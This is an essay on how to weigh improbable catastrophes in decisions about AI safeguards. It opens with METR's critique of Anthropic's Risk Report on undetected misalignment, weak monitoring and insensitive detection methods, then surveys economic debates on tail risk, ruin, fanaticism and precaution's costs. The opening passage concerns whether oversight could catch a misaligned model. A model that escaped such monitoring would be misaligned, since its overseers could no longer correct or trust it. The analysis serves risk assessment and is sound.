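The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a scenario model with words in place of numbers. It argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In everyday usage, those phrases could mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, which leaves a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. They could equally mean 0.1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.025% chance, 32 times lower.

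METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on material missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

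They also weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. This may be the most damaging criticism, because a test that gives the same answer nearly every time provides little evidence for that answer. For example, if the methods returned "low" 95% of the time when the risk was low and 70% of the time when it was high, a reader who was 90% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 92% sure after a "low" result.

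METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed during the company's review. Ajeya Cotra wants outsiders to have much more information. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing is premature.

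If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that assurance lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November, with much greater access to internal data, METR reviewed the same risk in the July models. It again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

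## How much should an improbable catastrophe count in a decision?

People who accept that a catastrophe is possible must still decide how much to pay to make it less likely. Suppose, as in the first invented example, that a general purpose model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. This would prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year, a quarter of the safeguard's price, but some reasonable decision rules still favour buying it.

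### Four rules and one safeguard

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected loss, including the safeguard's cost | $100 million a year | $250 million a year | No |
| The same, plus 5% of the average loss in the worst 1% of years | $600 million | $500 million | Yes |
| A yearly chance of catastrophe no higher than 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
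| Least bad worst case, whatever its probability | $100 billion | $100.2 billion | No |

A decision-maker who prefers the first rule has to believe that a dollar lost in a disaster matters no more than a dollar spent on prevention. That is reasonable for a large country. A $20 trillion economy growing by 2% a year would make up for a $100 billion loss in three months.

The decision-maker also has to trust the estimates. The safeguard would pay for itself if the yearly chance were 1 in 250, or if the loss were $400 billion. It would also pay for itself if the chance were equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Those chances are ten times higher and ten times lower than 1 in 1,000, but their average is about 1 in 200. Uncertainty about a probability can raise the expected loss, so someone who follows the first rule shouldn't simply use the middle of the range.

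A charge for bad years makes sense for anyone who can't spread the loss. Economists usually assume that money matters more to people when they have less of it. In one common version, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose wealth has halved. A loss of L to someone with wealth W then counts as

L × W / (W − L)

For the $20 trillion economy, a $100 billion loss counts as $100.5 billion, so the adjustment hardly matters. For a company worth $125 billion, the same loss counts as $500 billion, and the safeguard is worth buying. The 5% rate in the table is what an insurer might pay to keep money in reserve for its worst years, and any rate above 3% gives the same answer. Some analysts penalize variance instead, but heavy-tailed losses may not have a finite variance.

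A ceiling on probability suits people who believe that no ordinary benefit could justify some disasters, or who think they can estimate the chance of a disaster better than its size. The rule ignores cost, so it would require this safeguard even at $20 billion a year. Once the chance was down to 1 in 2,000, it would give no reason to spend another $1 million to cut it to 1 in a million. Applying the ceiling requires far more precise estimates than the expert forecasts of AI catastrophe provide. Regulators would also have to decide what the ceiling covers, because ten models that each just meet it would together have about a 1 in 150 chance of causing a disaster each year.

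The fourth rule counts against the safeguard, even though it sounds the most cautious, because the disaster remains possible either way and the safeguard adds $200 million to the bill. Only withdrawing the model would satisfy someone who follows this rule. The philosopher John Rawls, who used a similar rule in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with intolerable outcomes. General purpose AI may meet the first and third conditions, but more than a billion people use it, presumably because they care about the gains.

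### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued most about heavy tails in the context of climate change. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the "dismal theorem", which describes conditions under which the expected loss of welfare has no upper limit. It rests on three assumptions:

- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.
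- Nobody can rule out in advance that consumption will fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so analysts have to infer it from limited data.

If C is future consumption as a fraction of today's and η (eta) is the strength of risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). With η = 2, its value quadruples when consumption halves. This example assumes that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution. If analysts know the standard deviation of that distribution, severe falls are so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit is finite. If they have to estimate it, they must average over all its possible values, including large ones. The logarithm of C then has a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More data makes the tails thinner, but never thin enough to make the expected value finite.

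The table shows why, with η = 2. Its last two columns multiply the value of an extra unit of consumption by a measure of how probable such a fall is. For a fall of y in the logarithm of consumption, the measure is e^(−y²/2) for the normal tail and y^(−10) for the power law.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Weighted by normal tail | Weighted by power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/148 of today's | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
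| 1/22,000 | 485 million | 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 |
| 1/485 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 23,000 |

Under the power law, worse outcomes eventually contribute more and more to the total, so it grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

People would starve long before consumption reached the last row, so Weitzman set a floor. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If society values its survival at 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Weitzman calculated that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe if they valued survival at 1,000 times yearly consumption. At 100 times,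 his formula gives 33%. Both answers are finite, but choosing between them requires knowing how much society values its survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem's assumptions are too strong. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay, even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. But societies accept tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem leaves out policy choices. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, there is no reason to spend more on them, however bad they are.

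Nordhaus then looked for tails heavy enough to cause the problem, mostly using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of the tail exponent ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, he calculated that the expected value of an extra unit would become infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion. But he appears to have mixed up two kinds of exponent. The threshold is η = 3 for a tail exponent of 3, and η = 2.3 for an exponent of 2.3. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Robert Pindyck, 2010) puts the usual range of η at 1.5 to 4, so Nordhaus's data are less reassuring than he thought. National slumps are also an imperfect guide to a global catastrophe, because when one country slumps, others can still trade with it and send aid.

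Pindyck made a more basic objection to the theorem. If the value of an extra unit of consumption can become very large but not infinite, the expected benefit of prevention is finite even with a heavy tail. He compared a Pareto distribution of future warming with an exponential one, each giving about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. In one version, the value of an extra unit stopped rising once warming reached a certain level. If that level was below a threshold of just under 10°C, the thin-tailed exponential justified more spending, because it made moderately severe warming more likely. A heavy tail alone therefore does not determine how much to spend.

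In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) answered that infinity was "a side show". His main concern was that the results depend heavily on how an analyst limits the worst losses, as the gap between 33% and 83% shows. He compared policymakers to a homeowner whose advisers disagree, one saying fire insurance is unnecessary and the other that it is essential. If both seem equally credible, the homeowner shouldn't choose at random, because wrongly going without insurance costs far more than wrongly buying it.

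In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) described his position as a middle ground. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, try many assumptions about extremes and respect any conclusion that holds across them. In a later journal article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that tail events need careful attention and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

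The critics were right that the infinite answer comes from applying a convenient formula to levels of consumption at which nobody could live, but a finite answer can still be almost arbitrary, as Weitzman argued. Both points matter for catastrophes that could destroy most of what people have. They matter little for the $100 billion safeguard, because the loss is only 0.5% of the economy. Even for the larger catastrophes, the case for taking the tail seriously doesn't require the theorem. Quiggin (2017) left out heavy tails, unbounded losses and outcomes with a probability of 1% or less, and still found that the upper tail of climate sensitivity accounts for most of the social cost of carbon dioxide.

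### Why ruin is different

Weitzman worried about climate change partly because its causes are so slow to reverse. The studies he cites suggest that if emissions stopped, about 70% of the excess carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a century and 40% after a thousand years. If a pollutant clears quickly, a government can wait to see how bad the damage is before acting. Some harms from AI can be handled the same way, such as those from a faulty chatbot, which a company can withdraw within hours. Others can't, because nobody can recall a virus once it has started to spread.

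In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that ordinary risk analysis works for limited harms but fails for ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of increasing a player's wealth by 10% and a 1% chance of taking everything. Each round raises expected wealth by 8.9%, so someone who looks only at the mean would always play again. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 5,000 times the starting amount, but 63% of players have nothing. After 500 rounds, more than 99% have nothing, and the average is high only because the few remaining players are so wealthy.

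A society that faces a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion can expect about one such loss in a thousand years, and will grow richer in the meantime. If the same chance applied to extinction, the society would have a 63% probability of dying out within a thousand years. A fixed ceiling on the yearly chance isn't enough in the very long run, because even at a constant 1 in 1,500, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. If the chance started there and halved every century, the probability of never being ruined would be about 87%, so a falling ceiling is better than a fixed one for irreversible harms.

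Taleb and his co-authors didn't apply this reasoning to every danger. They excluded nuclear power, because its accidents do mostly local damage, and included genetically modified crops, because living things can spread. Weitzman disagreed about the crops. He argued that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, so a plant bred for human purposes is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Both sides took extreme risks seriously but disagreed about how one technology could cause them. The same problem would arise with AI, because someone has to judge which of its failures could spread beyond recovery, usually without having seen such a failure.

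### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can manipulate a rule that multiplies probability by loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal gives the mugger a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of being honest. Under the rule, Pascal should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is worth more than $100 quadrillion. In the same way, someone could invent a 1-in-a-trillion chance that a safety project will save a quadrillion future people, and conclude that it saves a thousand lives on average.

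Letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide everything, which philosophers call fanaticism, is hard to avoid. One response is to ignore any danger with a chance below a threshold such as 1 in a million. But that rule would ignore each of a thousand independent dangers with a chance of 1 in 2 million. The chance that at least one of them occurs is about 1 in 2,000, the same as the chance of disaster with the safeguard in place.

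Another response is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examined the drawbacks of doing so in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose a certain benefit is repeatedly made 1% less likely and ten times as large. Each change looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 changes the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who prefers the original benefit must reject at least one of the changes, however large the extra reward, or accept that a series of improvements can leave them worse off. Hayden Wilkinson concluded in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

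A practical reply is to ask what evidence supports the probability. Pascal has no more reason to think that the mugger will reward him for handing over the wallet than that someone else will reward him for keeping it, so the two imagined rewards cancel out. A laboratory trial or a study of past epidemics gives a reason to favour one side. The AI forecasts in the previous section are also far higher than 1 in a quadrillion. They range from tenths of a percent upwards, and people routinely insure their houses against risks of that size. The objection still applies to an analyst who gets a large answer by multiplying a chain of guesses by trillions of future lives.

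Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need such calculations, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risk than governments currently do. They think arguments based on the very long-term future go too far, because those arguments would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

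### How much is it worth spending on AI risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a model whose main calculations give no weight to future generations. US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

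What people should spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, if s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls for each 1% increase in spending. In figures that Jones considers cautious, effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and the value of life is 180 times yearly consumption, so the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

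Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. It assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1% after ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averaged above 8% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in most cases.

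These large numbers come mainly from counting lives, not from an unusual attitude to risk. Counting lives could also change whether the safeguard is worth buying. If the rare event were an epidemic that killed a million Americans, the loss would be $10 trillion at $10 million a life. Halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of it would save $5 billion a year, 25 times the safeguard's cost. The first rule alone would then justify buying the safeguard.

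However, Jones's results depend heavily on the size of the risk. With his other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best budget is zero if the extinction risk is below about 0.24%, but nearly a sixth of GDP if the risk is 1%. Expert estimates of AI risk span a much wider range. His figure for effectiveness is also largely a guess, since nobody knows how much spending $1 trillion would reduce the risk. The model supports finding out which measures work more strongly than it supports any particular budget.

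### The costs of caution

Precaution can cause disasters too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, and so the principle forbids them all. For example, a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and an AI developer that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may slow work on a vaccine.

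Suppose the $200 million safeguard creates a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of a different $100 billion disaster, perhaps by delaying the response to an epidemic. The combined chance is then about 1 in 1,430, which exceeds the ceiling of 1 in 1,500. The best reply to Sunstein is that assessors should examine the tail risks of both adopting and forgoing the safeguard. Weitzman agreed that the tail risks of proposed remedies need weighing too, and Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle against catastrophe that accounts for the cost of precautions.

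The benefits of AI may also be heavy-tailed. A few discoveries, such as a cure for a common cancer, could be worth more than all the drafted emails combined. If each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a discovery worth $1 trillion, the expected value is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that reduced that chance by a tenth would cost $100 million a year in expected lost discoveries, twice what it saves in expected disaster losses. An assessor who studied only typical use would miss this loss too.

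Defenders of caution reply that delay usually only postpones a benefit, whereas ruin is permanent. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. But people who die during the delay lose the benefit permanently. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000.

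In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, rather than deploying AI now or never having it, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. A pause is useful only if safety research makes progress during it and competitors don't keep deploying.

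Spending on extreme risks can also take money from preventing frequent, certain harms. If other programmes save a life for every $10 million, the $200 million could save 20 people a year. The safeguard's expected benefit of $50 million is equivalent to saving five. Buying it to meet a ceiling would mean about 15 more deaths a year on average, such as those of people killed on roads that the government didn't repair. This objection is strong when the possible disaster is recoverable and the estimates are sound, but weaker if the disaster could be permanent or the $100 billion leaves out deaths. Some measures avoid the conflict, such as a system for reporting AI failures, which can help with both common faults and early signs of rare ones.

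Governments also have to divide money among possible catastrophes. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. No country can spend 120% of its GDP, so it would have to spend less on each than separate analyses would justify. The 15.8% in Jones's baseline would have to compete with spending on pandemics, nuclear war, schools and hospitals. A government can't divide a limited budget using only the maximum worth spending on each danger. It would also have to compare how much harm each extra dollar prevents, which requires estimates of both probability and loss.
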